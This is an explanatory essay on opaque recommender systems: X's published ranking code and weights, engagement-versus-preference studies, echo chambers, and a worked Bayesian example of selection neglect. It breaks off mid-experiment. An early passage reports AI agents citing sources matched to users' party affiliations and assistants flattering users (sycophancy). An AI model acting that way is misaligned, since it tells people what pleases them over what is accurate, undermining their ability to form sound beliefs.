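# Opaque personalisation and recommendation: biased belief, dependence and disengagement

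## Personalised systems, opacity and epistemic harm

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, from a much larger pool and orders them for a user. Recommenders fill the home pages of YouTube, Netflix and Amazon and the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Most rely on personalisation, which means using data about a person to adapt what they see.

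In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi describe a recommender system as a function that takes information about a user's preferences and predicts how the user would rate unfamiliar items. Practitioners often summarise the task as finding good items, but that description is incomplete until someone decides which items the system can choose from, what counts as a good recommendation and how to measure success. A shop can count a recommendation as good if it leads to a purchase. A news site wants relevant recommendations but can't observe relevance directly, so it may count clicks instead.

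Social media companies mostly measure success by engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and watch time, used as a sign of interest. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a practical reason. A company may care about revenue, user satisfaction or even civic life, but the software can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post in the feed produces a record of what the user did with it. A ranked feed orders candidate items for each user by a number called the ranking score. A chronological feed has no ranking score and lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.

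Newspaper editors also select and order items, but their front page is the same for every reader. A subscriber who suspects a slant can therefore compare it with a rival paper or with what the neighbours made of it, and can learn over the years what the paper tends to leave out. A personalised feed is shown to only one reader and changes with that reader's behaviour. Lingering over a story today changes tomorrow's selection, whether or not the reader meant anything by it. Editors also usually have some view about what deserves space, whereas platform engineers, on Narayanan's reading, try not to have one. They apply the same optimisation to entertainment, health information and political speech, and use behavioural data to determine what ranks highly.

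Personalisation has since spread from feeds to AI assistants. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI agents, includes a case study in which the agents cited sources that matched users' preferences or party affiliations. Its discussion adds that users of commercial assistants often don't know how much the systems store about them. An assistant may also adapt more crudely, by agreeing with or flattering its user, which researchers call sycophancy.

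### What the filter is for

The case for some kind of filter is strong. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced algorithmic ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, even though those feeds held mainly posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. Narayanan also gives the example of Princeton, New Jersey, which is too small for anyone to run an account devoted to its restaurants. TikTok can find the occasional Princeton restaurant video among accounts that mostly post about other things, and show it to the few people who would care. Going back to chronological feeds would not remove the problem of selection, because newest-first is also a rule for deciding what people see, and it too favours accounts that already have a large reach.

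The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, also starts by conceding that the world is full of bad sources and that a good filter directs attention to the reliable ones. People can't avoid trusting others by checking everything themselves, since they depend on one another for most of what they know. But a network of reliable sources can still leave out important topics. Nguyen imagines someone whose whole social network consists of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears all about new opera and contemporary art in New York but may miss that the country is sliding into fascism, even if everything the professors say is true.

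### Why users cannot see how it works

A system is opaque when its users cannot find out how and why it selected the items it shows them. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell studied systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring, and traced their opacity to secrecy, technical illiteracy and the nature of machine learning.

Researchers disagree about how secretive companies are about their recommender systems. Milano and colleagues write that companies treat the details of working recommenders as closely guarded industrial secrets. Narayanan thinks the secret formula is largely a myth, because engineers from the big platforms discuss their designs at conferences and much of the basic logic is in well-known research papers. These positions are closer than they look, because the details that engineers publish are useful to other engineers but differ from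 those a user or a regulator would want. Companies have disclosed far less about how their systems affect people. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company examined the effects of its own algorithms.

Even if a company published everything, most users could not read the code, which is the illiteracy Burrell had in mind. Specialists would also struggle past a certain point, because a model learned from data need not contain anything a person would recognise as a reason. Matrix factorisation, a technique that came to prominence through a competition Netflix launched in 2006, is an example. It starts from a table of users' reactions to items and works out hidden attributes and preferences that, combined, roughly reproduce the table. One attribute may happen to track comedy, but the algorithm gives it only an arbitrary identifier, and a real system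 may have hundreds or thousands of attributes. Milano and colleagues conclude that users who gained access to their own profiles might find categories that match nothing in their experience of themselves.

Systems can also be opaque because they change while users are trying to learn them, a source of opacity not on Burrell's list. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decisionmaking*, named a version of this problem "update opacity". It occurs when even an expert cannot say, on inspection, why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain that people who use a system for a while develop a sense of when to trust it and where it tends to fail, and that an update can make that sense wrong without anyone noticing. They are mainly concerned with high-stakes uses such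 as medicine, but the point also applies to feeds. In 2012 YouTube switched from optimising its recommendations for clicks to optimising them for expected watch time, so a viewer who had worked out what a place at the top of the list meant would no longer have been right.

Feeds are a harder case than the medical one because they can change without an update. A classifier returns the same output for the same input, as Mateescu points out in *Educating for Adaptive AI Awareness*, but a recommender's output changes as it adjusts to what the user does. Different users may also get different versions on the same day, because platforms run A/B tests, in which they give a modified system to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Helmond, in *Notes from #MIT8*, a record of a 2013 conference session on algorithms, mentions that there might be ten million versions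 of the search engine Bing running at once. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, writing at Social Science Space (2018), concludes that no single version can be identified as the real algorithm.

These sources of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure can counter secrecy, teaching can counter illiteracy, and complexity calls for simpler models or some kind of translation. None of these remedies keeps a user's knowledge current when the system keeps changing, and Ferrario and Hatherley warn that announcing every change would only overwhelm people with notices. Nguyen, following Boaz Miller and Isaac Record, notes that people have trouble correcting for a filter they cannot see.

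### Harms, wrongs and epistemic agency

Epistemic harm is damage to a person's beliefs or to their ability to form, check and revise them. Picking up a false belief about a vaccine is a clear example. A person whose beliefs are mostly true has also suffered epistemic harm if they have lost the means or the habit of checking them.

That second person has lost some epistemic agency, which is a person's control over how they form and revise their own beliefs. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, explains the idea through Claire, a character borrowed from an earlier philosophical paper. Claire grew up among racists, believes that white people are superior, and then learns that there is no scientific evidence for it. Coeckelbergh adds AI to the story. A propagandist may use profiling to target her. Her feed may carry only voices like those she grew up with, though nobody intended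 that. Or she may keep seeing statistics that correlate skin colour with success in her society and mistake them for a causal explanation. In each case she remains free in principle to change her mind, but doing so has become harder.

Coeckelbergh answers the objection that nobody controls their beliefs without settling whether belief is voluntary in any sense, which philosophers have long disputed. He argues that even if I cannot decide to believe that it is raining, people can evidently step back from a belief and reflect on it, most of them value being able to, and an environment can make that easier or harder.

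Wronging someone is also different from causing them a bad outcome. Suppose a company's feed shows a voter only one side of the case on a tax reform, because those posts keep the voter scrolling, and that side happens to be right. The voter now has a true belief. If anything is wrong, it is how the company treated the voter. Milano and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing lost utility from violated rights, and by accepting that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if the risk never comes to anything. They compare this to a negligent doctor whose patient recovers anyway. Dunne and Kotsonis similarly conclude that a person can suffer an epistemic wrong without an epistemic harm. They limit this claim to epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs such as disbelieving a speaker out of prejudice, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show that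 recommenders wrong anyone.

The distinction affects which questions evidence can settle. An experiment can test whether a feed gives people false beliefs. Even if the feed does not, the company might still have wronged its users, for instance by treating each of them as an optimisation variable, a quantity that a system predicts and influences to raise its objective. Deciding whether that is a wrong requires argument. Even how to classify opacity is unsettled. Milano and colleagues place it under utility, which seems slightly inconsistent with their remark that it diminishes the user's autonomy, since they count encroachment on autonomy as a violation of rights.

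Dependence can mean using a system more than one wants to, as when someone sits down to watch one video, watches forty and wishes they hadn't. This sense compares use with the user's stated preference, which is what they say they want as opposed to what their behaviour suggests. The system may also cause a preference shift, a change in what the user wants that comes from what it shows them. Dependence can also mean relying on the system to find or judge information, which can happen even with very light use. A person who spends five minutes a day on a feed and assumes that anything important will turn up there depends on it heavily in this sense. Since everybody relies on others for most of their knowledge, such reliance is a worry mainly when the person has no way of telling that it has become misplaced.

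Disengagement can mean leaving a system, using it with resignation, or ceasing to inquire for oneself. Leaving may be sensible. Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app for six months, decides that it has brought no lasting benefit, and quits. A resigned user stays but has given up on influencing what appears. Someone who has stopped looking things up may still use the app every day, so the company counts them as a loyal customer even though they have withdrawn from inquiry.

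### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Worries about personalised information are older than today's feeds. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the idea of a "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper tailored to one reader's tastes. Students at the lab had already built a customisable paper called Fishwrap. Negroponte saw the Daily Me as a convenience, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Republic.com* (2001), saw it as a danger to democracy, because citizens who chose their own news might never encounter the views they had left out, and like-minded groups tend to drift towards extremes.

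Sunstein's reader chose what to read, but in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) the internet activist Eli Pariser described software that chooses for the reader, using data about past behaviour and usually without the reader's knowledge. Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during that year's revolution. One friend's first page of results gave prominent links to the uprising and another's had none. This was thin evidence. When a journalist had five people of differing politics run several searches that same year, the results barely varied, and field experiments have since tested the idea on a much larger scale. The idea caught on at once as a description of a possible mechanism, and people began to use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably.

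Nguyen argues that this conflates two different conditions. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. Pariser's filter bubble is one example, and moving to a neighbourhood where most people vote as you do can create another. An echo chamber is a community whose members may hear outsiders but have already learned to distrust them. Nguyen's main example, from a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the mainstream media as a whole and gave listeners reasons in advance to distrust anyone who disagreed.

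Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers can both make people overconfident. Nguyen describes someone who believes in the Paleo diet, gathers a circle of trusted peers because they share that belief, and then becomes more confident because they all agree. Their agreement was guaranteed, since they were chosen for holding the belief. Overlooking this is a form of selection neglect, which means treating filtered evidence as if it were a fair sample. The two conditions need different remedies, however. New information can burst a bubble, because its members have no prior reason to dismiss the person who brings it, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief, because trusted insiders have predicted that hostile outsiders would say such things.

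A recommender can create a bubble on its own by ranking some voices so low that nobody sees them. An echo chamber requires someone to discredit outside voices, though a feed that rewards engagement may spread that person's posts widely. A user whose feed is full of the other side's most infuriating moments, presented with contempt, is not in a bubble but may still be in an echo chamber. Counting the opposing posts people see therefore cannot settle whether a feed is harming them.

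## How a feed turns a person's behaviour into a ranking

Users of X, formerly Twitter, see the For You feed by default when they open the app, and the company has published much of the feed's code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the current system's code on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish it and republish it every four weeks. The developer nisalrenuja (2026) dates the next major update to 15 May. A larger release on 13 August included the numbers that set how much a like or a reply counts.

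### From a history to a shortlist

Suppose a user cycles to work. In the past month she has liked photographs of old bicycles, watched a video on brake repair to the end and replied angrily to several posts that called cyclists a menace. When she opens the app, the system fetches this history along with facts about her account, such as whom she follows. X's documentation for the May version (X, 2026) also lists the topics she follows, her IP address, her mutual follows and a record of the posts the system has already shown her.

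Engineers used to design many of a recommender's inputs by hand, such as a rule favouring authors whose posts the user has clicked before. X says it has removed every such feature, along with most of its rules of thumb, and that a model now works out relevance from the engagement history. So the cyclist's angry replies can count as signs of interest, just as her likes do. The history records her reply to a post, but not that she then closed the app in a bad mood.

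The system next gathers candidate posts from two places. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows. A component called Phoenix finds posts by strangers using a two-tower model, which is a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user and her history into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other turns each post into an embedding. The system then multiplies the user's embedding by each post's, entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Real embeddings are much longer, but if the cyclist's were (0.9, 0.1), a post at (0.8, 0.3) would get 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) would get 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and probably drop out.

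This step cuts millions of posts to a small set, and a stranger's post that isn't selected never gets a ranking score. Filters then remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. They also remove posts older than 48 hours, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the August code.

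### From probabilities to a score

The surviving posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model that its sister company xAI had released. For each post, the May version estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, following the author and dwelling on the post. Four of the fifteen are negative: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking them and reporting the post.

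X's model scores each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on what else is in the batch, so the system can store and reuse it. But this also means the model never evaluates the feed as a whole. If ten posts about menacing cyclists each look likely to draw a reply, the model doesn't take into account that there are ten of them.

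The system then combines the probabilities into the ranking score:

score = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

Here *a* is an action, P(*a*) is the predicted probability that the user takes it, and wₐ is the weight X has assigned to it. The model learns the probabilities from data, but somebody at the company has to decide how much a reply is worth compared with a like, because the model can't learn that from the same data.

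A feed's ranking depends heavily on how much weight it gives each kind of response. In an example with invented weights, a like counts for 1 point, a reply for 10 and a tap on "not interested" for −20. Post A is a photograph of a restored bicycle, and Post B says that cyclists should be banned from main roads.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
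|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.10 | | 0.33 |

The cyclist is more than three times as likely to like the photograph as to like Post B, and twice as likely to tap "not interested" on Post B as on the photograph. Post B still ranks higher because she is five times as likely to argue with it.

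The code then adjusts the sums in several steps. It first shifts and rescales them, according to Mintlify's guide to the code, *Scoring and Ranking*. Some such shift is necessary because later steps multiply scores by numbers below 1, which would raise a negative score. In the August configuration, posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. Each further post by the same author keeps less of its score, down to a minimum of 25%. Another component then reorders the list so that neighbouring posts resemble each other less. Antipov notes that X knowingly gives up some predicted engagement for this variety. A separate boost lifts some new posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

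The system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. Some safety labels hide a post from people who don't follow the author but leave it visible to followers. The author still sees the post on their profile and gets reactions from followers, but new readers stop arriving.

### What X has published and what it has kept back

The early releases contained the formula without its numbers. The January and May code named the weights but gave no values for them, so a reader could see that replies counted without knowing whether they counted more than likes. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, by a German media research institute, doubted that releasing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of the Grok model remained unclear. The August release filled in the weights. Antipov lists these among others:

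| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by private message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of reports a post has collected. X added a note the next day to explain this, because many readers had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for the average post, reports subtract less than half of what likes add, despite their much larger weight. It's harder to explain why the penalty for a mute is almost twice the penalty for a block, an oddity that Social Media Today also pointed out.

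The August weights change the result of the example. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.216 = −0.116, and Post B scores 0.015 + 0.25 − 0.432 = −0.167, so Post A, the photograph, ranks first. If the chance of a "not interested" tap were ten times smaller for both posts, Post B would rank first again, by 0.22 to 0.08. The ranking can therefore depend on how well the model predicts a reaction that users seldom record. If someone is annoyed by a post and replies to it without tapping "not interested", the reply may lead the model to show them more posts like it.

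X also keeps changing the weights. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, the weight for "not interested" had moved to −55.72 by early December, and the weight for a like had risen to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty had fallen from about 86 to about 79, even though its weight had become more negative. The ratios between weights determine the order of posts in the formula, since doubling every weight would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

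Other parts remain private. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, notes that Phoenix's trained parameters, the numbers the live model learned from users' behaviour, are absent. X published the model's design, the code for training it and a small trained version that anyone can run. X left out how it builds a user's action history, the instructions it gives the AI that classifies posts, the advertising auction and several of the thresholds for its safety rules. An outsider can therefore multiply and add as X does but can't work out the probabilities for any real user. The cyclist could learn from the code that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but she still couldn't find out why Post B is at the top of her feed.

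### Engagement and what users value

A high weight on replies would do little harm if people mostly replied to posts they were glad to see. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether X's feed matches what its users care about. The study recruited 715 American users, a nationally representative sample according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Participants installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). They also filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which divides what people care about into nineteen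 values.

Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees With You*, the university's account of a study of X, reports that users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with than with content they found agreeable. The feed treated this engagement as a sign of interest and showed them more of the same. This seems to happen mainly through replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions but appeared to carry disproportionate weight in what the algorithm showed people next, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study also found that X showed more ragebait, meaning posts made to provoke anger, to people who called themselves Democrats, though the reason is unclear.

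The published weights make the finding about replies plausible. Under the August weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If every interaction other than a reply were a like, replies, at 6.8% of interactions, would supply about 42% of the positive points. The actual mixture is more complicated, and the participants' feeds may have been ranked with different weights. Still, a small number of arguments can supply a large share of the points when replies are weighted this heavily.

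People may still want a feed that conflicts with their values. A cyclist may think it worth her time to correct false claims about cyclists, and a person who cares about tradition may want to know what its critics are writing. A values questionnaire can't distinguish these people from those who wish they had never seen such posts.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets in February 2023 from the personalised timelines of 806 Twitter users, along with the newest tweets from the accounts these users followed. Each participant rated tweets from both sets and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological set. The algorithm's political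 tweets were also more often hostile towards the other political side (46% compared with 38%). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they did not prefer its political ones.

This is better evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference, because the same people judged both sets of tweets. But it concerns an older ranking system, and the gap is mainly about politics. For topics such as recipes or football, the algorithm may well show users what they would ask for.

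X has since changed how it treats some replies. By December, Mick reports, a reply between two users who follow each other counted 20, and X had begun to label posts that fish for replies. X says the feed ignores predicted replies when it ranks a labelled post, though Mick could not confirm that this part was active. X had also written, but not switched on, a "negativity" rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew unusually many reposts or link clicks for its number of likes. Musk said in October that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, with uncertain effects on feeds, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported. Using reading time would give more influence to people who read without replying, although people also read infuriating posts to the end.

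### The case for counting behaviour

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that it already counts signs of dislike. In the August formula, a 5% chance of a reply adds 0.25 points, and a 0.6% chance of a "not interested" tap cancels that gain. When Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback, because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want. The analysis added that clearer controls would be far better. Negative feedback helps only users who know the button exists and believe that pressing it does something, or users whose behaviour resembles that of people who press it.

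Companies also have a reason to look beyond the next click, since a user who leaves brings in no revenue. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop of academics and industry experts. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning that more users keep coming back. They also found that platforms can raise retention further by adding measures of quality and by asking users in surveys what they want to see. Companies therefore have some incentive to listen to their users. But retention doesn't show whether a feed serves people well, because people also return to things they wish they could give up. Some economists model this as a conflict between two selves.

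Surveys also have faults. Most people ignore them, so a platform has to predict everyone else's answers from those of a minority. People may also describe who they would like to be, for example by claiming an interest in foreign policy when they actually watch videos of dogs. And people don't always know what interests them. A feed that relied on surveys might have missed the cyclist's interest in brake repair, because she didn't know she would enjoy it until she came across a video and watched it to the end.

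Ranking by stated preference can also narrow what people see. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt participants' timelines from the tweets each person had said they wanted, the new timelines contained less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other political side. The researchers warned that such a ranking might reinforce echo chambers.

All this makes a reasonable case for using behaviour as evidence, but a weaker one for giving each kind of behaviour its current weight, because the formula counts a reply from a delighted person the same as a reply from a furious one.

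### What other platforms count

Internal documents that reached the press describe formulas at TikTok and Facebook that are similar in form to X's but reward different things. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), an article by Ben Smith in the New York Times, describes an internal TikTok document containing a simplified equation. The equation multiplies predicted likes, predicted comments, expected playing time and the chance that the user plays the video each by a value, then adds the results. According to the document, TikTok optimises for retention and time spent in order to gain more daily users. Playing time suits a feed that shows one video at a time, because it records precisely when viewers lose interest, even if they never tap anything.

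YouTube relies more openly on surveys. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, then one of its vice-presidents, explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few people respond, YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give. The ranking therefore uses what viewers say they value, although for most viewers YouTube predicts this from their behaviour.

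Facebook reorganised its feed in 2018 around what it called meaningful social interactions. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that a like counted one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty. The company hoped to bring friends and family back together, but its researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. An angry-face reaction at first counted as much as a heart. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, reported that Facebook reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the company's documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active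 on Facebook as before.

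## How filtered evidence produces confident false beliefs

A ranked feed picks posts for the cyclist because she is likely to react to them, but she may also use them to judge whether a new cycle lane in her town has made the road safer. Ten posts saying that it has would be good evidence if she had drawn them at random from everything people in town had written. They would be much weaker evidence if the feed had picked them out of a hundred because she tends to like posts that praise cycle lanes. Giving the feed's ten posts the same weight as ten random ones is called selection neglect.

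People usually avoid mistaking selected evidence for a representative sample when they can see that someone selected it. Few diners assume that the framed reviews in a restaurant's window reflect the average customer's opinion. A feed doesn't remind users that its contents were selected, and a user who doesn't know about the filter can reach badly wrong conclusions even with perfect reasoning.

### Ten posts about a cycle lane

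Let A be the hypothesis that the lane has made the road safer and B the hypothesis that it hasn't. The cyclist starts out thinking them equally likely. People in town post about what they have seen, and each post supports A with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. The feed shows her a post supporting A with probability 0.8 and a post supporting B with probability 0.2. She scrolls until she has read ten posts, of which eight support A and two support B.

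If she takes the ten posts for a fair sample, she can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It tells her to multiply the odds on A by how many times likelier each post is if A is true than if B is true. For a post supporting A that number is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and for a post supporting B it is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.667. Her odds start at 1, so they become

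1.5⁸ × 0.667² ≈ 25.6 × 0.444 ≈ 11.4

Odds of 11.4 to 1 are a probability of 11.4 ÷ 12.4, or about 0.92.

To correct for the filter, she needs to know how often each kind of post reaches her, which differs from how often people write it. If A is true, posts that support A and get through make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of everything written, and posts that support B and get through make up 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.08), or 85.7%, of what she sees supports A. If B is true, the shares are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for B, and 72.7% of what she sees still supports A.

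| | If A is true | If B is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written that support A | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Posts written that support B | 40% | 60% | 0.667 |
| Posts shown that support A | 85.7% | 72.7% | 1.1786 |
| Posts shown that support B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 0.5238 |

With the ratios for the posts shown, her odds become

1.1786⁸ × 0.5238² ≈ 3.72 × 0.2744 ≈ 1.021

This is a probability of 1.021 ÷ 2.021, or about 0.51. The ten posts are almost no evidence either way, because a feed like this one would show her roughly eight posts in favour of the lane whether or not the lane worked. Because the filter removes most posts supporting B, each one that she sees cancels about four posts supporting A, instead of one as in a fair sample.

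The arithmetic that led to 0.92 is correct. A perfect reasoner who believed the posts were a fair sample would get the same answer, and reading more posts would only increase the error. Suppose B is true and she reads fifty posts, 36 supporting A and 14 supporting B, about what this feed would deliver. If she treats them as a fair sample, they give odds of more than 7,000 to 1 that the lane has made the road safer, when it hasn't. A reader who knew the two pass rates would give A a probability of about 0.04 after reading the same posts. So the feed still contains plenty of information, but only a reader who knows how the filter works can use it.

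Even if she did not know how the feed was filtered, she could suspect a slant. If she thought it equally likely that the feed favoured A at these rates, favoured B at the same rates or had no slant, her belief after the original ten posts would be about 0.59. That is much closer to 0.51 than to 0.92, so allowing for a slant removes most of the false confidence, but only if the possibility occurs to her.

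She would also benefit from knowing how many posts the feed had held back, which feeds don't usually display. Most of the posts it holds back support B, so each one is a little evidence for B. If she learned that it had held back only two posts while showing her these ten, the probability of A would be 0.88, but if it had held back twenty, the probability would be 0.08.

All these rates are invented, and nobody outside a platform could find the real ones for a given user. A real filter may not favour what the user already thinks. The evidence on replies suggested that X's feed can favour posts that people want to argue with. Selection neglect then produces a different false belief, about what the other side is like. Milli and colleagues found that the political tweets Twitter's algorithm chose were angry more often than the newest ones, so a user who took them for a fair sample would think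 political talk on Twitter was angrier than it was.

### When people know the filter

A user who has never heard of ranking can hardly correct for it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants in a laboratory at the University of Bonn earned money by estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer information source then showed more of the numbers, favouring those that agreed with the guess. Someone who had guessed "above" saw every remaining number over 100, and saw lower ones only if there were fewer than three high ones. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

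Correcting for the hidden numbers is simple. After a guess of "above", each hidden number must be 50, 70 or 90, so it is 70 on average. In one task, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were hidden, and counting each as 70 gives (520 + 140) ÷ 6 = 110, which happened to be exactly right. The median estimate was 120 in the group that had to fill in the 70s itself, and 110 in a control group that received the same information with the 70s shown on the screen.

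Enke scored each estimate on a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means simply averaging the visible numbers. The group with the filter scored higher than the control group in all eight tasks, by 0.4 to 0.6. The filter group's expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

One might picture everybody correcting a little and stopping too soon, but the individual answers look different. About half the participants followed a stable rule from task to task, and 87% of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. This suggests that people who neglect the filter have mostly not thought of it, and several variations on the experiment support that reading:

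- When the source chose numbers at random, so that there was no slant to correct, many participants still averaged what they could see and ignored what they knew about the rest.
- Harder arithmetic on the visible numbers increased neglect, even though the missing numbers were just as easy to work out.
- A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers off the screen cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30.

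Most participants could also do the calculation needed to correct for the filter. When Enke asked them directly for the average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. But people who had already done six tasks, and had seen the true answer after each, neglected the filter as much as people who hadn't. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw the estimates of two others who had received the same selected information, and most stuck to their own.

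Someone scrolling through a feed on a phone faces worse conditions than the participants in Bonn in nearly every respect. They have more to distract them than six numbers, aren't told the rule and seldom learn the true answer. But they have other sources, which the participants did not, and a good share of the participants still corrected well for the filtering. The experiment also recorded participants' estimates but not how sure they were of them, so it is better evidence that filtering biases beliefs than that it makes people overconfident.

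Experiments have also found this neglect when other people's choices filtered the evidence. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people played an investment game in which they could learn from other players' results. Results existed only for investments that somebody had thought worth making, so they made investing in general look better than it was. Players showed strong selection neglect, which did more harm when the other players were more sophisticated. This may be because skilled investors leave a record of successes that newcomers mistake for typical results.

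Telling people that evidence has been filtered can lower their confidence without making their estimates more accurate. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng gave 200 people identical reviews, described either as an overall summary or as a selection filtered to their preferences. People who thought the reviews were filtered felt less confident in their decisions because they wondered what was missing and what the filtering was for. The label alone caused this doubt, so a harmless selection would have caused just as much.

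People may not notice on their own that they need the reminder. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with algorithms that were accurate, biased or noisy, and then estimated how much each had influenced them. The biased algorithm worsened their judgements as much as the accurate one improved them, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

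### Learning about aliens from a recommender

Enke's information source applied a fixed rule to one guess, whereas a recommender keeps adjusting to what a person does, which in turn depends on what it has already shown them. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025), in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, built a small recommender of this kind and used it to teach people about something they couldn't have opinions on.

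Participants learned about invented, crystal-like aliens in eight categories. Each alien had six features, such as its brightness, its curvature and the radius of a circle, and a grey box covered each feature until the participant clicked on it. Participants saw one alien in each of 128 learning trials, then sorted new aliens into the categories and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

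Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025), the press release on the study, reports 346 participants. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports 343, of whom 200 remained after the researchers excluded incomplete or poor-quality sessions. The results in the main article come from those 200, in groups of 20, which are small for comparing groups.

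The researchers adapted their algorithm from a design that YouTube's engineers published in 2016. It kept a profile of each participant, made up of six numbers that estimated how likely the participant was to uncover each feature. Every number started at 0.5, and after each trial it became

(times uncovered + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

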